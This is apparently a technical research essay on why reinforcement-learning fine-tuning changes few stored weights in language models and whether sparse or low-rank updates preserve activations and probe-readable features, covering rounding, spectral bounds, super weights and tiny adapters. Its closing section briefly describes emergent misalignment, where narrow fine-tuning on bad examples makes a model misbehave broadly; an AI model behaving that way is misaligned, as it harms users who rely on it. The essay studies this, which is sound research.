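The KL penalty used in some RL algorithms has little effect on how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

The source of the training text matters much more. In rejection-sampling SFT, the model writes several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. This method has no RL objective, but its data is close to what the model already writes, and its updates were sparse in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, leaving 91.2% of weights unchanged. DPO, which these papers class as RL, made dense updates when trained on data unlike the model's own text. It left only about 7% of weights unchanged, roughly the same as ordinary SFT. When the model had first gone through SFT on similar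 data, DPO left 81.4% unchanged.

These comparisons mix training runs by different developers, who may have used different learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses a smaller learning rate than SFT because larger ones make it unstable. In their experiments, RL became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$. Some of the usual gap between RL and SFT in how many weights change may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from whose text the model learns from.

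Yu and colleagues separated the source of the text from the kind of feedback by studying on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model supplies a target distribution for every token. This feedback carries far more information than the single success or failure mark that RL usually provides. In a matched comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distillation still left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, against 26.6% for SFT on fixed data. This suggests that sparse rewards do not explain the sparse updates.

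Their results also point to something simpler. They measured the size of each update by dividing the norm of the change by the norm of the original weights. Across all 13 pairs of models they examined, sparsity falls almost in step with the size of the update, whatever the training method. These are some of the pairs:

| Training | Relative size of update | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| RL, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.039% | 88.0% |
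| On-policy distillation, DeepScaleR teacher | 0.049% | 83.0% |
| RL, DeepScaleR | 0.073% | 77.9% |
| On-policy distillation, JustRL teacher | 0.117% | 69.8% |
| RL, JustRL | 0.497% | 34.7% |
| SFT, DeepScaleR comparison | 0.828% | 26.6% |
| Offline distillation, Qwen-Math | 11.936% | 3.1% |

JustRL is an RL model, but its update is much larger than the other RL updates, and its sparsity is closer to that of SFT. One would expect this if the count mostly reflects how many changes are large enough to survive rounding and exceed the tolerance.

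There is also a theoretical reason for training on a model's own text to produce small updates. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, bound the expected gradient $g_i$ of each weight:

$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[(\partial_i \log \pi(y|x))^2\big].$$

$F_i$ is the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to weight $i$. The factor $s$ depends on the training method. For RL, it reflects how much the rewards vary between answers to the same prompt, and with success or failure marks of 1 and 0 it can't exceed 0.5. For SFT, it is

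$$s = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\nu(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}-1\right)^2\right]},$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution that the training answers come from. If the answers come from the model's own distribution, $s$ is zero. It can become very large if they include answers that the model would almost never write.

This bound covers only one step, and a small gradient does not guarantee a small step under Adam, which rescales gradients. Whether successive steps point in the same direction probably matters more. *Do We Need Adam?* compares each new gradient with the momentum, the running average of earlier gradients. Their cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and -0.007 in RL, so the RL steps had almost no consistent direction.

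If a weight takes 400 steps of $3\times10^{-6}$ in the same direction, it moves $1.2\times10^{-3}$, about ten times the distance needed to change a stored value near 0.05. If the directions are random, it typically moves only $\sqrt{400}=20$ step lengths, or $6\times10^{-5}$, which is half the distance needed. The same learning rate and rounding could then give a dense update in SFT and a sparse one in RL. This extrapolates from one comparison, but it would explain why both training data and number format seem to matter so much.

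### Where the changes land

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes updates look sparser than they are, but they argue that it doesn't fully explain the sparsity. The training software they used, verl, accumulates updates in float32, so small changes aren't lost at each step. They also found that different runs tend to change the same weights. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model, which they argue steers RL away from the main directions of its weight matrices.

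They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they took the positions that had changed in either run and calculated the share that had changed in both. In one layer's matrices, this share was 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 for independently chosen positions. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar overlap between two runs with different random seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, against 36.7% by chance.

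But rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself. Small weights need smaller updates to change their stored value, and all five runs began with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues find that RL changes small weights more often than chance. They also rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's function, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They read this as causal evidence for their account, but the same edits move the large and small weights to new positions, so rounding alone should produce at least some of the drop.

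Measurements that don't depend on rounding give better evidence that location matters. Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information before any training. The top 1% contained 47.4% of the weights with the largest gradients, whereas a random 1% would contain 1% of them. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85.2% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 98.8%. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse. So Zhu and colleagues seem to be right that the pretrained model influences where learning happens, even if their overlap figures partly reflect rounding.

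Two runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares two RL models layer by layer and finds that their updates are nearly orthogonal.

### Why sparsity is a poor candidate for the cause

RL as commonly practiced, with Adam, bfloat16 and a low learning rate, usually leaves many or most stored weights unchanged, so the first step of the argument is true in that setting. If a deployed model runs in bfloat16, the weights that rounded back to their old values are the same as before in every computation it performs.

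The number of weights that change can vary greatly while performance stays about the same. Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 models performed just as well without sparse updates. SGD and AdamW gave Qwen3-8B nearly equal scores while changing very different numbers of weights. These results concern task performance, not features, so the models with sparser updates may still have preserved their features better. Comparing the models' activations and testing old probes on them would show whether they did.

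Sparse updates seem unlikely to be the reason a model keeps its original features after RL. For example, RL in float32 might slightly change nearly all of a model's weights. Rounding the original and trained models to bfloat16, as developers routinely do before release, would then make many of those weights identical again. Rounding moves each weight by at most about 0.4%, and the rounded model will normally behave almost exactly like the unrounded one. Any original features that survived RL were therefore already present before rounding made the update sparse.

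A more plausible claim is that an update's small size protects the features, and sparsity is only a sign that the update is small. Yu and colleagues' measurements fit the link between sparsity and small updates. If size is what matters, it makes more sense to measure it directly than to count unchanged weights. The count treats a weight that moved by one rounding step the same as one that moved by a thousand, and a model with 99% of its weights unchanged could still have large changes in the other 1%.

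## How much a sparse or low-rank weight change can move activations

The second step of the argument is that changing few weights leaves activations nearly unchanged. This is mostly a claim about matrices, so we can check it with algebra. It is false in general, because changing 0.05% of a matrix's entries can rotate every activation vector by 45 degrees. It is much closer to true when the changes are also small and don't align with one another or with the inputs. RL updates do seem to be small, but there is less evidence on how they align.

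### The bound for one layer

Take a single linear layer that turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. If training adds $\Delta W$ to the weights, the output for the same input moves by $\Delta W x$. The length of that vector depends on the spectral norm of $\Delta W$, which Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, define as the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector:

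$$\|\Delta W\|_2 = \max_{v \neq 0}\frac{\|\Delta W v\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta W x\| \le \|\Delta W\|_2\,\|x\|.$$

The number of changed entries does not appear in this bound. It matters only in combination with their size. If $k$ entries change, none of them by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|\Delta W\|_2 \le \|\Delta W\|_F \le \varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

Without a limit on $\varepsilon$, a small $k$ does not limit how far activations can move. Changing one weight by $c$, in row $i$ and column $j$, moves coordinate $i$ of the output by $c\,x_j$, which grows without limit as $c$ does. Conversely, adding $10^{-9}$ to all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix moves no activation by more than about 0.0004% of the input's length, although the update sparsity is zero.

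### A sparse change that rotates everything

Let $W$ be the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which passes every activation through as it is. Group the coordinates into 2,048 pairs, and replace each pair's block on the diagonal with a rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each block has four changed entries, so 8,192 entries change in total, twice the width of the matrix. This is 0.049% of the matrix's entries, so the update sparsity is 99.95%. Every pair of coordinates turns by $\theta$, so the whole activation turns by exactly $\theta$ for any input. At 45 degrees, the distance between the old and new activations is 77% of the activation's length. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, CKA stays at 1 at every angle, including those where a fixed probe fails.

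The identity matrix is a special case because almost all of its entries are zero. Rotating the output of a generic dense matrix $W$ in the same way requires replacing $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is the block rotation. Each row of $RW$ mixes two rows of $W$, so nearly all of the entries change. The example therefore refutes the general inference, but it does not show that a sparse RL update is likely to rotate an ordinary weight matrix.

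Transformers do contain something like an identity matrix, though, in the form of the residual connection. Consider a simplified layer that computes $x + Wx$. Adding $R - I$ to $W$ gives $Rx + Wx$, and this changes at most 8,192 entries however dense $W$ is. The part of the activation that the residual connection carries has turned by $\theta$. (Real attention and feed-forward blocks aren't a single linear map, so this is only a sketch of what is possible.)

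Such a rotation is implausible after RL because it requires large weight changes. A 45-degree turn needs off-diagonal changes of about 0.71, which is 35 times a typical weight of 0.02. If no entry can change by more than $10^{-4}$, the same pattern of changes turns the activations by less than 0.006 degrees.

### A low-rank change along one direction

The simplest low-rank update is $\Delta W = s\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. Its effect on an input is

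$$\Delta W x = s\,(v\cdot x)\,u,$$

so the output always moves along $u$, by an amount proportional to the component of $x$ along $v$. Suppose that a layer's activation had norm 10 before the update, that $u$ is orthogonal to it, and that $s=2$ and $v\cdot x=5$. The update adds a vector of norm 10 at a right angle. The activation turns by 45 degrees and its norm grows to 14.1.

If $u$ and $v$ are spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, this requires changing each weight by only $2/4096$, or about 0.0005, which is about 2.4% of a typical weight of 0.02.

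The update acts as a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. If $v\cdot x=0$, the activation doesn't change. The score of a fixed probe with direction $w$ changes by $s\,(v\cdot x)(w\cdot u)$, so even a very large change in the activation doesn't affect the score if $u$ is perpendicular to $w$.

Sparsity and rank are independent here. The rotation above has a sparse update of full rank, this one is dense with rank one, and a change to a single weight is sparse with rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates are sparse but nearly full-rank. That combination puts no limit on how far activations move, because rank counts every direction in which the update has any effect, however weak.

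*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) computes the singular values of $\Delta W$ for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answer. The largest singular value stands out, the next few fall away quickly, and the rest decline slowly and almost linearly. Most of the gain in reasoning came from the rank-one part of the update, even though that part accounts for a minority of its squared norm. An update can therefore be nearly full-rank while its main effect on behaviour comes from one direction.

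### Changes of the size that RL makes

If training changes 20% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix by $10^{-4}$ each, the norm of the change, $\|\Delta W\|_F$, is 0.18. If the original entries are random with standard deviation 0.02, that is 0.22% of the norm of the matrix. This is a realistic size for RL, where Yu and colleagues measured relative changes of about 0.04% to 0.5%.

The spectral norm still depends on how the entries are arranged. Yang and colleagues give the standard approximation $\sigma(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$ for an $m \times n$ matrix with independent random entries of standard deviation $\sigma$. This approximation gives the first and last rows of the table, and direct calculation gives the other two.

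| Matrix | Spectral norm |
|---|---|
| Change with random positions and random signs | 0.006 |
| Change with random positions and equal signs | 0.08 |
| Change with equal signs, packed into one square block | 0.18 |
| The weight matrix itself | 2.6 |

With random signs, no input moves by more than 0.6% of its length, which is tiny compared with the weight matrix's own effect on it. This best case strongly supports the argument. A fully aligned change can move an activation about 32 times as far while changing the same number of weights by the same magnitude.

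For a randomly chosen input $x$, the average squared length of $\Delta W x$ is $\|\Delta W\|_F^2\|x\|^2/4096$ however the weight changes are arranged, which gives a typical change of 0.22% relative to $Wx$. Aligning the changes concentrates their effect on inputs near one direction and leaves the outputs for other inputs almost unchanged. A test on generic text might therefore show almost no change even if the activations for a particular kind of prompt have moved a lot.

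The gap is much larger for a single probe. For an input $x$ and a probe direction $w$ of length one, the random-sign change typically moves the probe's score by about $0.000045\,\|x\|$. A change with the same Frobenius norm that maps $x$ onto the direction $w$ moves the score by $0.18\,\|x\|$, 4,096 times as much.

Unfortunately for the argument, gradient training tends to align updates with inputs. When a linear layer takes one gradient step on one example, the update is

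$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This has rank one, and its only input direction is $x$ itself. For that example the activation therefore moves by the full amount that the norm bound allows. Yang and colleagues also checked larger batches, in image classifiers 300 units wide. They used the stable rank, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2/\|\Delta W\|_2^2$, which discounts weak directions. It stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, and the updates stayed well aligned with the inputs.

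In an $n$ by $n$ matrix, a rank-one update can have the same spectral norm as the randomly initialised weights even if its entries are $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller, which is 64 times smaller at a width of 4,096. Whether the weights of a wide network have moved "only a negligible amount" therefore depends on whether the change is measured by its entries or by its spectral norm.

Even at the learning rates used in RL, small changes to individual weights can add up to a large low-rank change. A simplified version of Adam takes the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the learning rate. For a single example, this step is rank one. In a layer 4,096 wide, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its spectral norm is $10^{-6}\times 4096$, or about 0.004. Zhu and colleagues trained one model at this learning rate for 320 rounds of four updates, or 1,280 updates in total. If 1,280 such steps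 all had the same direction, their sum would have a spectral norm of 5.2, twice that of the weight matrix, but no weight would have moved by more than 0.0013.

If the steps had unrelated directions instead, the spectral norm of the total would be about 0.01 or less. The gradient directions in *Do We Need Adam?* suggest that RL is much closer to this case. But that evidence comes from one comparison, and the large first singular value in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* suggests that the steps do accumulate to some extent. So small RL updates probably leave most activations at a given layer close to their original values, but this conclusion depends on the size and directions of the updates, which the number of changed weights doesn't measure.

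### Adding up across layers

A model has dozens of layers, and each one receives activations that earlier changes have already moved. For a stack of linear layers with activations $h_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$, Yang and colleagues write the change at layer $\ell$ as

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1}.$$

The term $\Delta W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ comes from the change in the layer's own weights, and $W_\ell \Delta h_{\ell-1}$ comes from the change in its input. The last term, $\Delta W_\ell \Delta h_{\ell-1}$, is the product of the two changes and is negligible when both are small.

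Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates nearly all weight matrices about equally sparsely, so every layer should contribute to the change in activations. Applying the norm bound 32 times, once per layer, gives a ceiling on the total change. With the random-sign change from the table, each layer's relative change in spectral norm is 0.22%, and the ceiling is about 7% of the largest possible output. With the fully aligned change, the ceiling is over 800%, which is too high to be useful. Actual changes will usually be far smaller, since reaching the ceiling would require every layer's change to line up with the one before.

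Residual connections let differences accumulate across layers. A difference that enters the residual stream at layer 3 is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a difference worth 1% of the stream's length. If the directions are unrelated, the total is about 5.7%, because it grows with the square root of the number of layers. If they all point the same way, the total is 32%, enough to turn an activation by up to 18 degrees.

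Normalisation in the next block removes any change that only lengthens an activation, and divides a perpendicular change by the activation's length. A perpendicular change of norm 10 turns an activation of norm 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of norm 100 by only about 6 degrees. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL almost never changes the normalisation layers' own weights, at least in their stored values after rounding.

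Changes to a layer's weights and inputs can also cancel. If $W_\ell\Delta h_{\ell-1}$ equals $-\Delta W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ and the product term is negligible, layer $\ell$ produces the same output as before. Yang and colleagues assume that the cancellation is not exact. Exact cancellation is unlikely in ordinary training but easy to construct.

### Dense changes that leave the output alone

Take two linear layers in a row, so that the hidden activation is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Choose any rotation $R$, and replace $W_1$ with $RW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2R^\top$. Then

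$$(W_2R^\top)(RW_1)\,x = W_2(R^\top R)W_1\,x = W_2W_1\,x.$$

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden activation is now $Rh$. For a generic $R$, nearly every weight in both matrices changes, so the update sparsity is close to zero. A probe with direction $w$ fitted on the old $h$ will almost certainly fail, because a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions makes $Rw$ nearly perpendicular to $w$. A refitted probe with direction $Rw$ still works.

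This example and the sparse rotation show that there is no general relation between how many weights an update changes and how much the activations move. A sparse update can rotate all the activations. A dense update can rotate them without changing any output, or it can leave them almost unchanged, as adding $10^{-9}$ to every weight did.

The construction requires a pair of layers with nothing nonlinear between them. If a ReLU comes between $W_1$ and $W_2$, a general rotation changes the output, although reordering the hidden units still does not. Attention layers contain a suitable pair. Each attention head computes a value vector for every token, averages these vectors with weights that depend on the context, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Averaging rotated vectors gives the rotated average, so one can rotate the values and undo the rotation in the output matrix without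 changing the output.

### Zhu and colleagues' three gates

If neither sparsity nor a low learning rate is enough, something else would have to keep RL updates harmless. Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation in terms of the directions in which RL moves the weights. It uses the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which the component of an input along $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, stretched by $\sigma_i$. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values. In this account RL updates pass three "gates".

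At the first, on-policy training limits how far the model's output distribution can move in one step. For a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new model is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix (its diagonal is the per-weight sensitivity from the previous section). If the divergence is at most $K$, and $F$ has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses, then to leading order

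$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

Zhu and colleagues argue that this holds even without an explicit KL penalty, because common RL algorithms clip the ratio between new and old probabilities. In a run without the penalty, divergence from the starting model rose steadily but stayed bounded.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which they argue steers the step away from principal directions. They treat these as directions of high curvature, where a small movement changes the model's behaviour sharply. They support this with two classical results on how singular values and subspaces respond to a perturbation:

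$$|\sigma_k(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_k(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\phi_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces spanned by the top $k$ singular vectors. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the remaining pattern look sparse. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) restates the account to explain why RL updates are "off-principal rather than merely small", and extends it to distillation.

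That phrase goes beyond what the inequalities prove. They hold for any small update, including a small SFT update, whatever its direction. A limit on $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ allows longer steps where curvature is low, but it doesn't make the weights move in those directions. The KL bound also covers only a single step, and training takes hundreds or thousands.

The theorem's assumption about $\mu$, that curvature is positive in every direction the update uses, excludes the rotated pair of layers. Moving along $R$ doesn't change the outputs there, so the curvature in that direction is zero and a KL limit allows any amount of rotation. Because the loss is flat along $R$, plain gradient descent steps have no component in that direction, but Adam rescales each weight's step separately and can drift that way.

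Some of the experiments test update direction more directly. Zhu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix by its top singular directions and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". They then used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in separate runs on all the weights, only the principal half, and only the other half. After 320 steps, the mean scores on four mathematics benchmarks were 57.4, 53.8 and 55.4, respectively. After 500 steps, they were 58.6, 55.4 and 56.9. The differences are modest, but they go the way the theory predicts.

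The KL divergence from the starting model grew most slowly when only principal weights could move. If the theory is right that these weights mark high-curvature directions, steps of a given size should shift the outputs more, not less. Rounding may explain the result, since principal weights tend to be large and many small steps would be rounded away in the bfloat16 copy that the model runs on.

A comparison of LoRA variants fits the theory better. In RL, PiSSA, a variant that starts its low-rank update in the top principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed sooner. This is at least consistent with the idea that movement along principal directions does more damage.

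### What the rotation experiment tests

Zhu and colleagues offer causal evidence from editing two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 25, they rotated the value and output matrices as described above. In layer 20, they also shuffled the attention heads. The overlap between changed weights dropped in the edited layers but stayed high in the untouched ones.

The theory, however, describes pretrained geometry through singular values, subspaces and curvature, and a rotation preserves all of these and merely turns them relative to the coordinate axes. Suppose that plain gradient descent takes one step on the original value matrix $W$, with gradient $G$. On the rotated matrix $WR$ the gradient is $GR$, so the step gives

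$$WR - \eta\, GR = (W-\eta G)R.$$

The two models still compute the same function after this step and, by the same argument, after every later one. But the entries that changed by more than some tolerance will generally be in different places in the two models, so the overlap would fall in this experiment even if both had learned exactly the same thing. With Adam, the two functions are only approximately equal, because Adam's rescaling depends on the coordinates.

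The experiment shows that which weights change depends on the basis in which a model stores them, and that this basis can be altered without altering the model's function. A change in activations that affects later layers doesn't depend on the basis in this way.

### Spectral measurements and their limits

Zhu and colleagues also measured the spectrum directly in trained models. Their spectral drift is

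$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|},$$

where $\sigma(W_0)$ and $\sigma(W_+)$ list the singular values before and after training. They also computed the principal angles between the old and new top-$k$ subspaces. They examined an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT and then RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a very long RL run, and a 14-billion-parameter model to which other researchers had applied SFT and RL separately. RL caused very little drift and only small rotations in all of them, and SFT caused noticeably more of both. Models trained as agents or on human preferences showed the same pattern as the other RL models.

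The 14-billion-parameter comparison matched SFT and RL on mathematics performance but not on update size, which is a serious confound. The drift cannot exceed $\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W_0\|_F$, the relative size of the update. If a matrix changes by 0.073%, the figure Yu and colleagues reported for one RL model as a whole, its spectral drift is at most 0.073%, whatever the update's direction. Low drift after RL might therefore show only that the updates were small. Comparing updates of equal size would help separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

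Measurements of rotation conflict. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared the query, key and value matrices of attention layers before and after SFT or RL. The singular values hardly changed, but the singular vectors rotated by 25 to 30 degrees for the largest singular values and by nearly 90 degrees for the smallest. The rotations were nearly identical for SFT and RL.

The large angles at the bottom of the spectrum can arise with hardly any effect on the matrix, because singular vectors can mix freely when their singular values are almost equal. If 4,096 singular values lie between 0 and 2.6, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.0006. A change with a spectral norm of 0.006 is ten times that, so the bound on $\sin\phi_k$ allows any angle. The angles of 25 to 30 degrees at the top are harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' findings. Some of the difference may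 come from comparing individual vectors in one case and whole subspaces in the other, since a vector can rotate within a subspace that stays fixed.

Rotation of the singular vectors seems to matter more for behaviour than changes in the singular values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) restored either the old singular vectors or the old singular values in fine-tuned models. Restoring the vectors shifted performance much more than restoring the values, on the trained task and on others. This is partly expected, because if the singular values have hardly changed, restoring all the old vectors nearly restores the old matrix.

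*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead adds a penalty during SFT for rotating the top singular directions. All the weights remain free to change, so the update need not be sparse. Compared with ordinary SFT on mathematics data, the penalty better preserved the pretrained representations and improved the trade-off between performance on the trained task and on other tasks. This gives some reason to think the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

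Even so, one cannot read activations off the spectrum. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&0\\3&0&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have singular values 3, 2 and 0.1, so the drift is zero. Their top two singular vectors span the same plane, for both inputs and outputs, so the principal angles between the top-2 subspaces are also zero. Yet the input $(1,0,0)$ produced $(3,0,0)$ before the change and produces $(0,3,0)$ after it, a rotation of 90 degrees. A fixed probe on the first coordinate would lose its signal completely.

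An update as small as those RL usually makes could not produce this change, because $W'-W$ is larger than $W$. That conclusion follows from the update's small norm alone, without the preserved spectrum. The spectrum also doesn't account for the inputs. The activation change is $\Delta W x$, where $x$ is the input the layer receives from the earlier layers. These inputs may align with a direction that $\Delta W$ amplifies strongly, or have no component along it.

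Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in an online summary of their paper that the theory also explains why RL forgets less than SFT. It may, but they measured weights, output distributions and test scores, not activations.

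## Small weight changes that alter a model's features or behaviour

A language model can depend on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss per token) rose from 5.7 to 1,211. This edit has an update sparsity above 99.9999999%.

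So a real model can fail even when almost all of its weights stay the same. It is less clear whether its features changed, and whether training would ever produce a change like this.

### Super weights

When Yu, Wang and colleagues instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, average accuracy fell by less than one point, so size alone doesn't explain the super weight's importance.

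The super weight is in an early layer, in the down projection, which is the last matrix of the layer's feed-forward block. One coordinate $x_k$ of that matrix's input is already unusually large. The super weight $W_{jk}$ is large too, so their product dominates one coordinate of the output:

$$y_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i \approx W_{jk}x_k.$$

The residual connections then carry this huge activation through all the later layers, at the same position and with the same size whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the activation by 75%. When Yu, Wang and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation by hand, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

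The activations clearly changed, but a value that is the same for every prompt does not encode a property of the input. Earlier work treated such values as bias terms, constants that later layers rely on. Without the super weight, the model puts far more probability on words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with probability 81.4%, while the damaged model's top guess is "the", at 9.0%. These measurements don't show whether a sentiment probe would still work on the damaged model, because they cover only the outputs and one coordinate of the activations.

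Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the zeroing experiment on five models, using positions that Yu, Wang and colleagues had published. Zeroing between one and six weights ruined text prediction in all five. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the evidence is weak because they chose the weights differently in the two groups, and size was already known to be a poor way to identify super weights.

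They also tried training a small set of weights, which is closer to what fine-tuning does. They froze all of OLMo-1B except for a few thousand weights and trained those on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions:

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.3% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |

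The two runs with 4,096 weights have the same update sparsity, over 99.999%, but one improved the model slightly and the other reduced it to guessing. The random-position result comes from a single run, but the gap is far too large for the seed to explain. The authors call all the trained large weights "super weights", a looser use of the term than that of Yu, Wang and colleagues, who had found only a handful in any model. The trained weights also changed substantially, by 8% on average and by up to 31%, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the rate in the RL run by Zhu and colleagues described earlier.

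### Reasoning gains from tiny adapters

RL can also produce large changes in behaviour with very few trained parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for RL on mathematics. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-one adapter with about 3 million trained parameters, or 0.04% of the model's total, reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning when each method used its best learning rate. In larger runs on Qwen3-8B, both methods led to longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checking.

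Thinking Machines had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information training provides. If each attempt at a problem gives the model one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits. An adapter with 3 million parameters has more than enough capacity for that. SFT provides far more information per example because every token of the answer is a target.

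Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the top $r$ singular directions of each weight matrix $W$, collected in $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and adds

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = \sum_i c_i P_i,$$

where the $P_i$ are fixed random $r \times r$ matrices. Only the coefficients $c_i$ are trainable, and several weight matrices can share them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, going by the parameter counts in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Sharing one coefficient among about 15 of them therefore leaves 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

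With those 13 numbers, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT reached 84%.

These updates let the weights change in only a small number of ways, but they are not sparse in the sense of the original argument. Low-rank updates are usually dense, like the rank-one example in the previous section, so thirteen trained numbers can alter nearly every entry of all 196 matrices, although rounding to bfloat16 may undo many of the changes.

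Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from answering in the expected form. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and used a different test set-up, in which the same untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K. The average in this table covers six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
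| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, so the result can't be explained by formatting on one easy benchmark alone. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another group's earlier work, so the comparison may not be exact. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

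Neither of these studies tested whether features changed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, RL makes the model use existing features more often or in a different order, and probes trained before RL might still work well.

TinyLoRA's formula gives this some support. For an input $x$, the change in a layer's output is $U\Sigma R V^\top x$. With $r=2$, as in the main experiments, this change always lies in the plane of the two output directions that $W$ already stretches most, so no single matrix gains a new output direction. However, singular directions are not features, and many small changes could still combine into something new across a deep network.

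TinyLoRA also shows that RL can work without avoiding a matrix's principal directions. It confines RL to exactly those directions, and the model still learns. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL avoids them, because that finding comes from training where RL could change any weight.

### Broad misbehaviour from one direction

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Soligo, Turner and colleagues built a simplified version of the effect in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using rank-one adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a smaller set-up from earlier work that used a single rank-one adapter.

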